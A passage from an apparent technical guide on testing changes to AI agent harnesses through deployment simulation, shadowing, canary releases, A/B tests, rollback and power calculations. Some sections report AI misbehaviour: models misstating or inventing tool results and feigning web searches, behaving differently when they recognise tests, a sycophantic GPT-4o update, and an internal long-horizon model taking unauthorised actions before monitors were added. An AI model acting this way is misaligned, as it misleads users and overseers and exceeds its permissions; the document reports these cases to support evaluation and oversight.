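Teams can combine these options. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a language model to simulate tools for OpenAI's coding agent. They gave the simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and answers, and read-only access to network services. A second model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Pure guessing would give 50%.

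However, a simulator's answer may be convincing but false. For example, it may return "refund accepted" when the bank would have refused. Williams and colleagues also note that the original run helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path, which is when the simulator has to invent the most.

### Experience with shadowing agents

Adaptive, which makes accounting software for builders, describes in *No Blind Spots* how it shadows a set of small agents that read invoices. The live and shadow systems receive the same emails. The shadow system writes to a fresh nightly copy of the production database, and its credentials don't allow it to write to outside services or notify anyone. Accountants and other experts then review the differences between the two systems' results. Adaptive also tests each proposed code change on a fixed set of about 4,000 bills, which takes about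 eight hours.

Adaptive reports that it more than tripled the accuracy of one field, the cost code, in the first month. It doesn't give the starting figure or compare the shadow results with later accuracy in live use. Invoices also suit the method unusually well, because an invoice doesn't change in response to what the agent does.

Shadowing is older than language-model agents. *Shadow mode deployments* (2020) describes a team that ran classifiers for automated customer answers on live messages without sending the answers. People checked a sample of the decisions, and within days the team had error rates based on real traffic. Datadog similarly runs copies of production requests through ordinary software services, with read-only access. A classifier makes a single decision, so the team's experience is weak evidence of how well shadowing works for the later steps of an agent's run.

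*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare measurement of what a shadow stage adds. In its tests of upgrades to a robot's skills, 40% of the regressions that appeared in the shadow stage had not shown up in the earlier sandbox stage. The robot and its tasks were simulated, so the "live" runs were simulations too.

For most agents, shadowing is recommended but has no published results. *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI* (2026) advises replaying recorded tasks first and then mirroring live requests with side effects suppressed. The advice is sensible, but the paper doesn't measure how many regressions the method finds. Nobody can yet say what success rate to expect in live use from a candidate that agrees with the incumbent on 94% of shadowed requests. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who run deployed agents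 and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

### OpenAI's forecasts from production conversations

OpenAI has tested whether replayed conversations predict live behaviour. In December 2025 its researchers published a method called production evaluations, and in June 2026 Williams and colleagues described its successor, deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the candidate model write the next response. A grader counts how often the responses show each kind of misbehaviour, and after the release it does the same for live conversations.

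Regenerating only the next response avoids most of the divergence problem because nobody has to reply to the new response, but the method can't show how users would react. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, along with retrospective forecasts for earlier models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. One forecast was much closer. The rate at which the model misstated or invented tool results rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 responses, and the simulation predicted 198.

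The simulation also badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a closer forecast, too low by a factor of three. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

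The simulation was best at predicting large changes. In the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half, it got the direction right in 12. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got it right in 7. But a team doesn't know before a release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, the simulation got the direction right in 20 and the existing tests in 16.

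To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The largest errors persisted, which meant they came mainly from differences between the test setup and the live system rather than from changes in what users asked. The researchers suspect a mismatch in how they generated responses, which they have since fixed. A team testing a new harness could likewise find that the replay environment distorts its results more than the use of older requests does.

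These forecasts concern new models, mostly in chat. The main study left out business accounts, API traffic, the coding agent and conversations with attached files. Smaller teams may also lack conversations of their own. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with public chats from 2023 and 2024, and the forecasts were within a factor of about three on average. But the errors for the six categories most related to agents were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

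Real conversations have an advantage over invented tests because a model is less likely to take them for tests. When asked to classify material as live use or a test, one model labelled as tests 5.4% of live conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all of the traditional evaluations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, replayed conversations should give a better picture of its usual behaviour.

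### Regressions these methods find and miss

Replay and shadow traffic are best at finding faults that appear before the candidate diverges from the recorded run. If a harness edit makes the agent crash on long messages, or send a date in a format the order tool rejects, a few thousand real requests will probably include one that triggers the fault. A changed first decision is also easy to see, because both configurations faced the same situation. A jump in token use like the one in version 0.1.5 of Qwen Code should show up too, although token counts for later steps are only approximate if the tools return invented answers.

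Shadow runs are much less useful for learning what users think of a change. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) looks for unknown failures in users' responses to a model, and shadow runs produce no such responses. Anthropic also could not have used a shadow run to learn how many users would object to a lower effort setting.

Replays and shadow runs can also miss faults that develop over a long session. A replay that skips an hour when the user was idle won't trigger a bug like Claude Code's loss of old reasoning. If the team gives the candidate the incumbent's history at every turn, the candidate never works from its own repeatedly summarised history, and repeated summarisation was one of the problems in Codex. When writes go to a stub, the team won't discover that the bank completes some refunds after reporting a timeout.

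### Cost, privacy and double execution

Shadowing doubles the model cost of every request it copies. At Bhardwaj's costs per run, 1,000 shadow runs could cost from about $30 to $15,000, depending on the agent. Grading the differences costs extra. Shadow lookups can also use up the shop's quota with an outside service and slow down the incumbent, so they need their own limit.

Replay also requires the team to store what customers said, unlike logging only token counts. Gretz and colleagues point out that capturing the full content of production traffic generally requires explicit user consent. Chronicle sensibly removes secrets before it stores a run, but redaction can break a replay. If it deletes a postcode that the identity check needs, the candidate will fail for a reason that wouldn't arise in live use.

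The most serious accident is an action running twice. If the shadow candidate has the live payment key by mistake, the customer gets £80 instead of £40. Some calls that look like reads also have effects. Fetching the next support ticket may remove it from the queue, and an identity check may text the customer a second code. Before copying any live traffic, the team should let the candidate attempt each of these actions on a test account and check the outside services' records to confirm that nothing happened.

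## Canary releases, A/B tests and rollback

Replay and shadow traffic can't show how customers respond to a candidate, so the team eventually has to let it serve some of them. Canary releases and A/B tests both do this while the incumbent keeps running, and Google's *Canarying Releases* calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process". But a canary release is meant to limit the damage while the team looks for serious harm, so it starts with few users and stops as soon as something goes badly wrong. An A/B test estimates how much the results of the two configurations differ, which takes many users on each, often half on each.

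Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 requests a week, and a candidate configuration pays a refund twice in 1% of them. An A/B test with half the traffic on each configuration would produce about 50 double refunds in a week. A canary with 5% of the traffic would produce about five, and the team could stop the canary after the first double refund.

Now suppose the candidate has no such fault but succeeds 94% of the time instead of 95%. Over a week's 500 canary requests, it would fail about 30 times, compared with about 25 for the incumbent. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size. Passing a canary therefore means that no dramatic failure occurred, and the team still needs an A/B test with enough requests to detect a small loss.

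### Choosing a control group

In Google's terminology, the canary is the part of the service that receives the change, and the control is the rest. The team needs separate figures for each, because if 5% of users get a candidate that fails on 20% of requests, the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which may look like ordinary variation. Recording a configuration hash in every trace makes it easy to separate the two groups.

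Google warns against comparing the service before and after a change, because time is one of the largest causes of variation. If a candidate were released on a Monday, its results would be compared with the incumbent's results from the weekend. If the shop released a change just after the holidays, a surge in returns would lower the success rate whatever the team had changed.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the service Google uses to automate the comparison. It tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control and returns a pass or a fail. An outage in the bank's payment service affects both groups, so it does not count against the candidate. However, a purely relative test can miss problems that the canary also causes in the control. If a candidate makes so many order lookups that it exhausts a shared quota, both configurations start to fail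 and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore recommends absolute limits as well.

The existing deployment can be an unfair control for a canary. *Best practices for configuring canary*, from the documentation of the open-source release tool Spinnaker, recommends starting a fresh copy of the current version at the same time as the canary, with the same size and the same traffic. Both then start with empty caches and new processes.

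For an agent, prompt caching may skew the comparison even when the baseline is a fresh copy of the incumbent. That copy sends the same text as the main deployment and may share its cache. A candidate with a new system prompt and little traffic will lose its cached computations more often, so it will look slower and more expensive than it would after full release. The team should probably distrust early differences in speed and cost until the candidate has a larger share of traffic.

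### A rollout in stages

The shop might plan the release of a new system prompt as follows.

| Stage | Customers on the candidate | Time | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | None | Three working days | Does the agent work in ordinary use? |
| Small canary | 5% | One week | Does it crash, pay twice or do anything forbidden? |
| Larger canary | 20% | One week | Are failures, costs or complaints clearly above the incumbent's? |
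| A/B test | 50% | Two weeks | How much better or worse are the results? |
| Full release | 100% | Ongoing | Does any group of customers have trouble? |

In the staff stage, employees should use the build, settings and feature flags that customers will get. InfoQ reports that many of Anthropic's staff did not do this before the faults of spring 2026. Employees should also use the agent as customers do, but they may still avoid confusing requests without noticing, because they know the products and how the agent behaves. The canary therefore has to be a random share of real customers. Volunteers would be more forgiving, but they may not resemble other customers.

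Google suggests starting with the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and adding subtler measures once the canary receives a larger share of traffic. It advises using perhaps no more than a dozen measures, because each one needs a definition of acceptable behaviour and adds false alarms. A measurement window longer than the canary can also cause false alarms. If a canary lasts 30 minutes and the dashboard counts errors over the past hour, an unrelated fault from before the release can make the canary fail.

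Each stage needs a waiting period because some faults take time to appear. Google Cloud calls this period bake time. Its rollouts typically take a week and move through progressively larger groups of servers, with no new group starting at night or on a weekend. Ordinary web services can use much shorter tests. Spinnaker suggests three hours as a starting point, and Google's automated analysis needs at least five minutes of data.

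Those times suit software that answers in a fraction of a second. For slower work, Google says the canary should last at least as long as one unit of work. That is a bare minimum for an agent, because some faults take longer to appear. The Claude Code bug that discarded old reasoning appeared only after an idle hour, and a customer may not notice a double refund until the bank statement arrives. A team can decide how long to wait before the next stage based on the slowest-appearing fault it wants to catch, but faults that take longer to appear may reach everyone.

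*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shorter scheme from an enterprise software vendor. A candidate that did better on golden tasks gets perhaps 10% of live traffic, then all of it if its results hold. This is quicker, but a fault that appears only under heavy load would affect no users in the first stage and then all of them at once.

Monitoring continues after full release. Google Cloud groups its customers by similar workloads and raises an alert when one group's results depart from the norm. If customers abroad send 2% of a shop's requests and their success rate falls from 95% to 60%, the overall rate drops by only 0.7 points, which is easy to miss without monitoring each group separately.

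Davidovič and Beyer believe that Google's service has prevented hundreds of serious outages, but they say its effect is hard to measure because nobody knows how bad a prevented outage would have been. Groups at Google that don't use the service have noticeably more incidents, though they may differ in other ways. The service monitors measures such as crashes and error rates, which don't register an agent refunding the wrong item. A team therefore can't assume that a canary will work as well for an agent unless the team also grades the agent's results.

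People can also defeat a canary check. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which engineers ignored a failed canary and released broken software. Google's service uses past results to determine what is normal for each system, so an engineer who keeps retrying a dangerous release can eventually cause the service to pass it.

### Keeping customers on one configuration

Suppose a customer asks for a refund and the incumbent configuration looks up the order, but her next message goes to the candidate, whose refund tool needs a reason code that the incumbent never asked for. If the refund fails, the team can't tell which configuration to blame. More generally, as Google points out, a canary's response may change a client's next request, and if the control handles that request, the canary has altered the control's results.

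Heule and Katz describe similar trouble when Cursor's users change models mid-conversation. The new model has to continue a history that another model produced with other tools. Cursor adds instructions that explain the takeover and steer the new model away from tools it doesn't have. The first turn after a switch is also slower and more expensive, because the new model can't reuse the old model's stored computations. Cursor has tried summarising the conversation when the user switches, but a summary can lose important details. Heule and Katz generally recommend keeping one model for a whole conversation. Two versions of one harness usually differ less than two models do, but the same argument supports keeping a session on one version.

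A simple way to choose which customers get the candidate is to calculate a number from 0 to 99 from each customer's ID and the name of the experiment. Customers with numbers below 5 get the candidate. Their numbers never change, so raising the limit to 20 adds new customers without moving anyone back. The harness stores the assigned version when a session starts, so later changes to the limit affect only new sessions.

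Assigning each customer to one version is usually better than assigning each session separately. A customer whose refund failed on Monday may write again on Tuesday, with less patience and a more complicated problem. If the candidate handled the first session and the incumbent gets the second, the candidate's failure makes the incumbent look worse.

For agents that several people share, it may be better to assign configurations by organisation. Suppose two developers work on the same code, one with the candidate and one with the incumbent. If the candidate writes confusing code, the incumbent then has to work with that code, so its results also get worse and the measured difference shrinks. Assigning the whole organisation to one configuration prevents this.

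Assigning whole companies to groups gives the team less evidence. Ten thousand requests from 40 companies are not 10,000 independent observations, so the team has to compare companies rather than individual requests. One large company with difficult code can also change the result for its whole group.

### Overlapping experiments

Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time. Suppose the shop tests a new description of the refund tool and a new method of summarising long conversations, and assigns each at random to half the customers. The success rates might be:

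| | Old summaries | New summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool description | 95% | 95% |
| New tool description | 95% | 87% |

Customers with the new description have an average success rate of 91%, as do customers with the new summaries. Neither change does harm without the other, but two separate dashboards would each show a loss of four points. The new description may rely on a detail that the new summaries leave out.

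Testing the changes one at a time, each alongside the old version of the other, would be no safer. Both would pass, but releasing them together would lower the rate to 87%. The team has to test the combination it intends to release. This is difficult with two small canaries, because if each change independently reaches 5% of customers, only 0.25% get both.

Changes also overlap by accident, as Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code did. A log of every active change and the customers it reaches would at least let investigators separate the groups afterwards.

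### Cursor's live tests

Heule and Katz's account, published on 30 April 2026, is one of the more detailed public descriptions of A/B tests on an agent harness. Cursor runs two or more versions of its harness at the same time and compares them on real usage. Heule and Katz don't say how Cursor assigns users to versions, how long a test lasts or how many sessions it includes.

Some measures are simple counts: latency, token efficiency, the number of tool calls, and the cache hit rate, which is the share of prompt text for which the provider can reuse stored computations. Heule and Katz consider these useful but incomplete. An agent that stops checking its work would improve on the first three, because it would finish sooner, use fewer tokens and make fewer tool calls. The cache hit rate concerns cost and speed, though it might have exposed the Claude Code reasoning bug, which also broke prompt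 caching.

Cursor measures quality with the Keep Rate, the fraction of the agent's proposed code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. If an agent proposes 200 lines and 150 are still there a day later, the rate is 75%. A low rate suggests that the user had to correct the work or ask the agent to redo it.

Keep Rate has several limitations. Users may keep code they never read, including code with security holes, and may delete good code because the plan for the product changed. An agent can raise its Keep Rate by attempting less, since users are more likely to keep short, obvious edits than ambitious ones. The measure also excludes requests that produce no code, such as questions about how a program works. Random assignment spreads changes of plan evenly between the two groups, but it doesn't correct for faults in code that users never read or for a candidate that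 avoids difficult work.

Cursor also has a language model read the user's replies to the agent's initial output. A user who moves on to the next feature was probably satisfied, while one who pastes in an error report was not. This captures problems that a count of surviving lines would miss, but it depends on users replying. Consider an invented test with 1,000 sessions on each configuration:

| | Satisfied reply | Dissatisfied reply | No reply |
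|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 600 | 150 | 250 |
| Candidate | 570 | 130 | 300 |

Among users who replied, satisfaction rose from 80% to 81.4%. But 50 more people left without replying, and some of them may have given up. The team should report sessions without a reply separately and check whether those users come back.

Jain says that Cursor looks for consistent movement across several measures because each one has gaps. This helps most when the measures fail for different reasons. But a user who doesn't notice a fault will both keep the code and sound satisfied, so both measures will miss it.

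Cursor also uses live experiments to find out what a part of the harness contributes. By removing the semantic search tool, which finds code by meaning, and comparing the results, it found that the tool mattered most for tasks such as answering questions about large codebases. An average over all requests could have hidden this difference between tasks.

### A negligible benefit

Cursor tested a more expensive model for summarising the context. Heule and Katz report, without giving figures, that it made a negligible difference to the agent's quality, so Cursor dropped the idea.

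"Negligible" could mean that the effect is tiny or that the test could not measure it. A better summary can help only in conversations long enough to need one. If those make up 10% of sessions and the new model improves their success rate by five percentage points, the overall rate rises by only half a point. Comparing only the sessions that reached a first summary would be more informative, and it is fair because the two versions of the harness behave identically up to that point.

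Dropping the idea was still reasonable, because a change that costs more should require evidence of a benefit. The same result would be much weaker support for replacing an expensive summariser with a cheap one. Cursor would then be releasing the change because it saw no difference, so it would need to know how large a loss the test could have missed.

### Tool-error alerts

Because faults can enter a harness after an A/B test ends, Cursor also monitors failed tool calls in live use. It treats every error of unknown type as a bug in the harness and triggers an alert when any tool's rate of unknown errors passes a fixed threshold.

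Other errors are expected in normal work, since a model sometimes proposes an incorrect edit or tries to read a file that doesn't exist. Cursor sorts these errors by cause: invalid arguments, an environment that differs from what the model expected, an outage at an outside provider, cancellation by the user, or a timeout. The cause is not always clear. A text search may time out because the tool has become slow, or because the codebase is huge and the model wrote an inefficient query. Cursor's alerts for expected errors go off when the rate rises significantly above a baseline.

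Cursor calculates a separate baseline for each tool and each model. Suppose one model fails on 2% of its edits, another fails on 6%, and each makes half of all edits. The overall error rate is 4%. If users move to the second model until it makes three quarters of the edits, the overall rate rises to 5% although nothing has broken. The rate would also rise to 5% if usage stayed the same and the first model began to fail twice as often, which would probably be a bug. With separate baselines, the team can distinguish these cases. During a canary, the team also needs separate counts for each harness version, since a fault in 5% of the traffic barely changes the overall rate.

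Heule and Katz report that a focused effort at Cursor in early 2026 reduced unexpected tool errors by an order of magnitude and made all tool calls at least 99% reliable, and often 99.9%. The difference between 99% and 99.9% matters in long runs because errors accumulate over many calls. Cursor also uses a language model to search its logs every week for new or more frequent errors and open tickets for them.

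None of this detects a tool call that succeeds but should not have happened, such as a refund for the wrong item. A slow decline can also fail to trigger an alert if the baseline comes from recent weeks, because the baseline rises along with the errors.

### When users liked the worse model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed its A/B test, then had to withdraw it within days, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. The update changed the model rather than the harness, but OpenAI could have made the same release decision about a new system prompt.

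The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on the list of things to test for. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions, and released the update.

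A larger A/B test would only have made the misleading result more precise, because OpenAI had partly trained the model to do well on its own test. The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and the update had added thumbs ratings to the training signals. OpenAI itself says that the A/B tests lacked the right signals.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Similarly, two edits that are harmless alone can damage an agent when a team releases both.

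The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. A prompt edit is useful in an emergency because it is fast, but it also creates a new configuration, in this case the faulty model with an untested prompt.

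OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and that it may add a test phase for volunteers who want to give direct feedback. Giving testers more weight is sensible, but OpenAI doesn't discuss the risk of false alarms. Someone may feel that something is slightly off about almost every release, and a company can't know how often those impressions are right unless it also records them for the good releases.

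### Deciding when to roll back

A team should choose its rollback triggers before the release, when nobody is yet hoping for a particular result. Some events should stop a canary the first time they happen, such as a payment to the wrong person or an attempt to use a forbidden tool. Relative thresholds such as "no more than 5% worse" work badly for these events because, as Davidovič and Beyer note, they fail when the normal value is close to zero, which is where the number of double refunds should be.

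Combined scores can hide these events. In Spinnaker, a group of measures can pass even if one of them fails, so its documentation recommends marking critical measures so that a failure in any one of them ends the canary.

Detecting more gradual problems, such as a higher failure rate or higher costs, requires comparing the new version with the control. Checking that comparison often increases the risk of a false alarm, so the threshold has to allow for repeated checks.

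*Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) describes Google's rule for a suspected fault, which is to roll back first and investigate afterwards instead of rushing out a fix. Hilton has seen rushed fixes fail to solve the problem or make it worse, because engineers under pressure make mistakes and skip the usual tests. He also recommends rolling back every few weeks even when nothing is wrong, to check that rollback still works.

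Automatic triggers are least reliable for long tasks. Suppose a coding agent gets 100 tasks at the start of a three-hour canary. Seventy take less than an hour, and 30 take about eight hours. When the canary ends, the dashboard shows results only for the short tasks. If the candidate damages the history whenever a conversation needs a summary, it may still have a perfect score, because the short tasks may finish before they need one. The team should group all runs by start time, treat unfinished runs as unknown, and wait for them to end before judging the candidate.

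### Restoring the whole configuration

A rollback has to restore everything that changed the agent's behaviour. For the shop, this includes:

- the system prompt, tool definitions and the code of the tools
- the model identifier and its settings, including the reasoning effort
- the rules for retries, summaries and stored context
- defaults, feature flags and permissions.

Reinstalling the old version of a program may not fully undo a release, because feature flags can change the program's behavior without changing its version. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code mention a setting that stops the program from fetching feature flags, so every flag takes its built-in default. Without that setting, two copies of the same version can behave differently, and a flag switched on for the candidate version may still be on after the rollback.

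A rollback also has to deal with data the candidate stored. If it saved a note such as "this customer prefers refunds without questions", the incumbent will read that note in the next conversation. Summaries and half-finished sessions may also be in a format that the incumbent can't use.

For database changes, Hilton recommends an intermediate version that adds no features but works with both the old and new formats. The shop could add a reason code to refunds in the same way. It would first release a refund tool that accepts a code but doesn't require one, then a prompt that tells the model to supply it. If the prompt causes trouble, the team can roll it back and the tool will still work.

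### Actions that remain after a rollback

A rollback changes what the agent does next. It does not recall emails, return money or bring back deleted files.

| Action by the candidate | What remains after the rollback | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds an order twice | The customer has the money | Ask for it back or accept the loss |
| Emails a wrong returns deadline | The customer relies on the date | Send a correction or honour the date |
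| Deletes a delivery address | The next parcel has no destination | Restore the address without overwriting newer changes |
| Starts a refund and stops halfway | The payment may or may not have gone through | Check with the bank before trying again |

In the last case, the rollback itself is dangerous, because the incumbent may restart an interrupted task from the beginning and issue the refund a second time. The harness can reduce this risk by sending a unique identifier with each refund, so that the payment service recognises and ignores a repeat. The rule that a session should keep its configuration does not apply when the candidate is doing harm. The team then has to interrupt the candidate's sessions, and a person may need to finish some of them.

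Precautions taken before the release limit harm more than any repair afterward. During the canary, the shop could hold each refund for an hour before paying it, mark records as deleted without erasing them, and cap the total that the candidate can refund in a day. With a £500 cap, wrong refunds can cost at most £500 a day, however quickly the agent works. Customers who wait longer for refunds may be less satisfied, so the control needs the same delay for a fair comparison. The configuration hash lets the team list every run that the candidate handled and check each action it took on outside systems.

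### A paused deployment inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes another model change, which the company stopped at the internal release stage. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that can work on its own for very long periods, and the model took actions nobody had authorised. The existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. Because few people had access and OpenAI was monitoring their use, it noticed the problem and paused access.

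OpenAI then wrote new evaluations based on the observed failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole run, since a series of steps can be unacceptable even when each looks harmless alone. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. A user who gets many false alarms may start to approve everything, and OpenAI says it has been tuning the system to interrupt less often.

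To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no counts and notes that the model does not always repeat the same action in a replay. It then restored limited access and, after several weeks, reported no serious evasion of the safeguards. This is encouraging, but an uncommon failure has few chances to appear among a small group of users over a few weeks.

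Although the small release limited the harm, one of the model's actions had an effect outside OpenAI. The company reversed it quickly, but others had already seen the result and used it in their own work. An agent that only employees can use may still be able to act outside the company, so its permissions need the same limits at the staff stage as in a public canary.

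## How large a drop a check can detect

A task suite, a canary release and an A/B test each give the team an observed success rate for the incumbent and another for the candidate. The team then has to decide whether chance alone could explain the gap. The number of runs needed depends mostly on the size of the drop the team wants to catch, and the team can calculate it beforehand.

### From a drop to a number of runs

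Suppose each configuration makes n runs, and the true success rates are p₁ for the incumbent and p₂ for the candidate. If the team repeated the whole test many times, the observed difference would scatter around p₁ − p₂. The standard deviation of that scatter is the standard error:

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

The team then chooses a false-alarm rate and a power. The false-alarm rate, commonly 5%, is the chance of flagging a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent. The power, commonly 80%, is the chance of flagging a regression of a stated size when one is present.

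If the two configurations are equally good, the observed drop will exceed 1.645 standard errors 5% of the time, so the team flags the candidate when the drop is larger than that. (This is a one-sided test, because only a drop counts against the candidate.) For 80% power, the true drop has to lie another 0.842 standard errors beyond the threshold. The true drop therefore has to equal 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors, and solving for n gives

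n = (z_α + z_power)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where z_α is 1.645 and z_power is 0.842. Bhardwaj uses the same formula for comparing two versions of an agent. Some results:

| Success rate of the incumbent | Success rate of the candidate | Runs needed of each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 155 |
| 95% | 90% | 341 |
| 90% | 87% | 1,396 |
| 58% | 55% | 3,374 |
| 95% | 94% | 6,424 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. The starting success rate matters too, because results vary most when success and failure are about equally likely. A three-point drop from 58% therefore takes more than twice as many runs to detect as a three-point drop from 90%. The 3% loss that Anthropic found in April 2026 is about this size.

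The formula can also be used to calculate how large a drop a suite of a given size can detect. A suite of 50 tasks, run once with each configuration, has 80% power only if the drop is at least from 90% to about 71%. It would detect a drop from 90% to 80% about 41% of the time, and a drop to 87% about 12% of the time. The calculation uses a normal approximation, which becomes poor when failures are rarer than about 1%.

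### How much identical runs differ

The formula treats every run as independent, but in a task suite both configurations attempt the same tasks. The smallest drop a check can detect then depends on how often the same configuration gets different results when it repeats a task.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this by treating one pass over all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified as a single measurement. The standard deviation between passes of the same configuration ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. They cite experiments by another group on the same benchmark in which the median was 1.2. From their own figures they calculated how many passes each of two agents needs, at 80% power and a two-sided 5% level:

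| Difference to detect | Passes with low noise (0.7) | Passes with median noise (1.5) | Passes with high noise (1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Thirty-six passes are 18,000 runs of each agent.

If the runs within a pass are independent, a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies that about 22% of the tasks will have different results in two passes of an unchanged agent. For the least noisy configuration, the share is about 5%.

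A small difference between two runs can change whether the agent solves the task. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were the same in both runs. Then the model planned to search for the class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put the method in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

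Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove this noise, and it can change the success rate. The rate for DeepSWE-preview in a minimal harness fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. A team that tested at temperature zero would have measured a different configuration from the one its customers use.

Neither harness in this study summarised long conversations, so the figures may not apply to agents that do.

A team can reduce the noise that comes from its test machines. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench first ran its tasks with ample time, processing power and memory, then set limits that did not affect the scores. Agents now time out less often, and most of the remaining errors are model refusals or answers that exceed the length limit.

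### Comparing results task by task

When both configurations attempt the same tasks, the team can compare them in pairs. The usual method is McNemar's test, which ignores every task on which the two configurations had the same result. If the candidate is no worse, a task that changed is as likely to have gone from fail to pass as from pass to fail. The test therefore asks whether the changed tasks look like a series of fair coin tosses. The number of tasks it needs is approximately

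n = (z_α + z_power)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

where d is the share of tasks that change result.

Suppose 6% of tasks go from pass to fail and 3% go from fail to pass. To detect this net drop of three points, the team needs about 620 tasks, each run once with both configurations. Without pairing, it would need about 1,400 runs of each configuration. In a typical test of 620 tasks, 37 would break and 19 would start to pass. If each changed task were equally likely to have gone either way, a split at least this lopsided toward failure would occur only about 1% of the time.

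The 9% figure is optimistic for many agents, since an unchanged agent with the median noise on SWE-bench Verified would get a different result on 22% of tasks when rerun. At that rate, detecting a three-point drop takes about 1,500 pairs. Pairing still halves the number of runs, because an unpaired test of an agent with a success rate around 34% would need about 3,000 runs of each configuration.

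*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested a similar calculation on real data. For each of three pairs of models from a public leaderboard, it calculated how many questions the comparison needed and drew 1,000 random samples of that size. McNemar's test reached the intended power. This supports the method, but the models answered single questions and differed by 6.3 to 10.1 points, a larger gap than most harness edits would produce.

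*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided McNemar test to detect whether a model has become worse. It recommends removing questions whose results are unlikely to change, because they cost money and add no evidence. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, this cut the sample by almost half while keeping most of the questions that did change. In the example above, if 310 of the 620 tasks never change, removing them doubles both the rate of change and the drop, so the test has the same power with half the tasks.

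Leaving out stable tasks is riskier for an agent harness, because a task that was stable under every past edit may still break under the next one, as the half-returned order did in the refund example. A team could leave these tasks out of its frequent checks but should run them before a release.

### More trials or more tasks

Repeated trials reduce the noise within each task, but they don't tell the team how the candidate would do on other tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two sources of uncertainty prediction noise and data noise. For T tasks with k trials of each configuration per task, the standard error of the difference is approximately

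SE = √[(v + d/k) / T]

Here d is the share of tasks on which two runs of the same configuration disagree, and v measures how much the true effect of the edit varies from task to task. More trials per task shrink only the d term, while more tasks shrink both terms.

Suppose two identical runs disagree on 12% of tasks, as in the Qwen Code study, and the true effect of an edit has a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks:

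| Tasks | Trials per task | Runs of each configuration | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 5.3 points |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 3.0 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.4 points |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 2.4 points |

Running 250 tasks once each is as informative as running 50 tasks 20 times each, and takes a quarter of the runs. With 50 tasks, the standard error never falls below 2.1 points, however many trials the team adds. Detecting a three-point drop with 80% power requires a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a 50-task suite is too small.

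Still, the first few repetitions help a lot. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons of language models, so averaging several answers per question can raise statistical power considerably. Running more trials is also often easier than writing another 200 good tasks.

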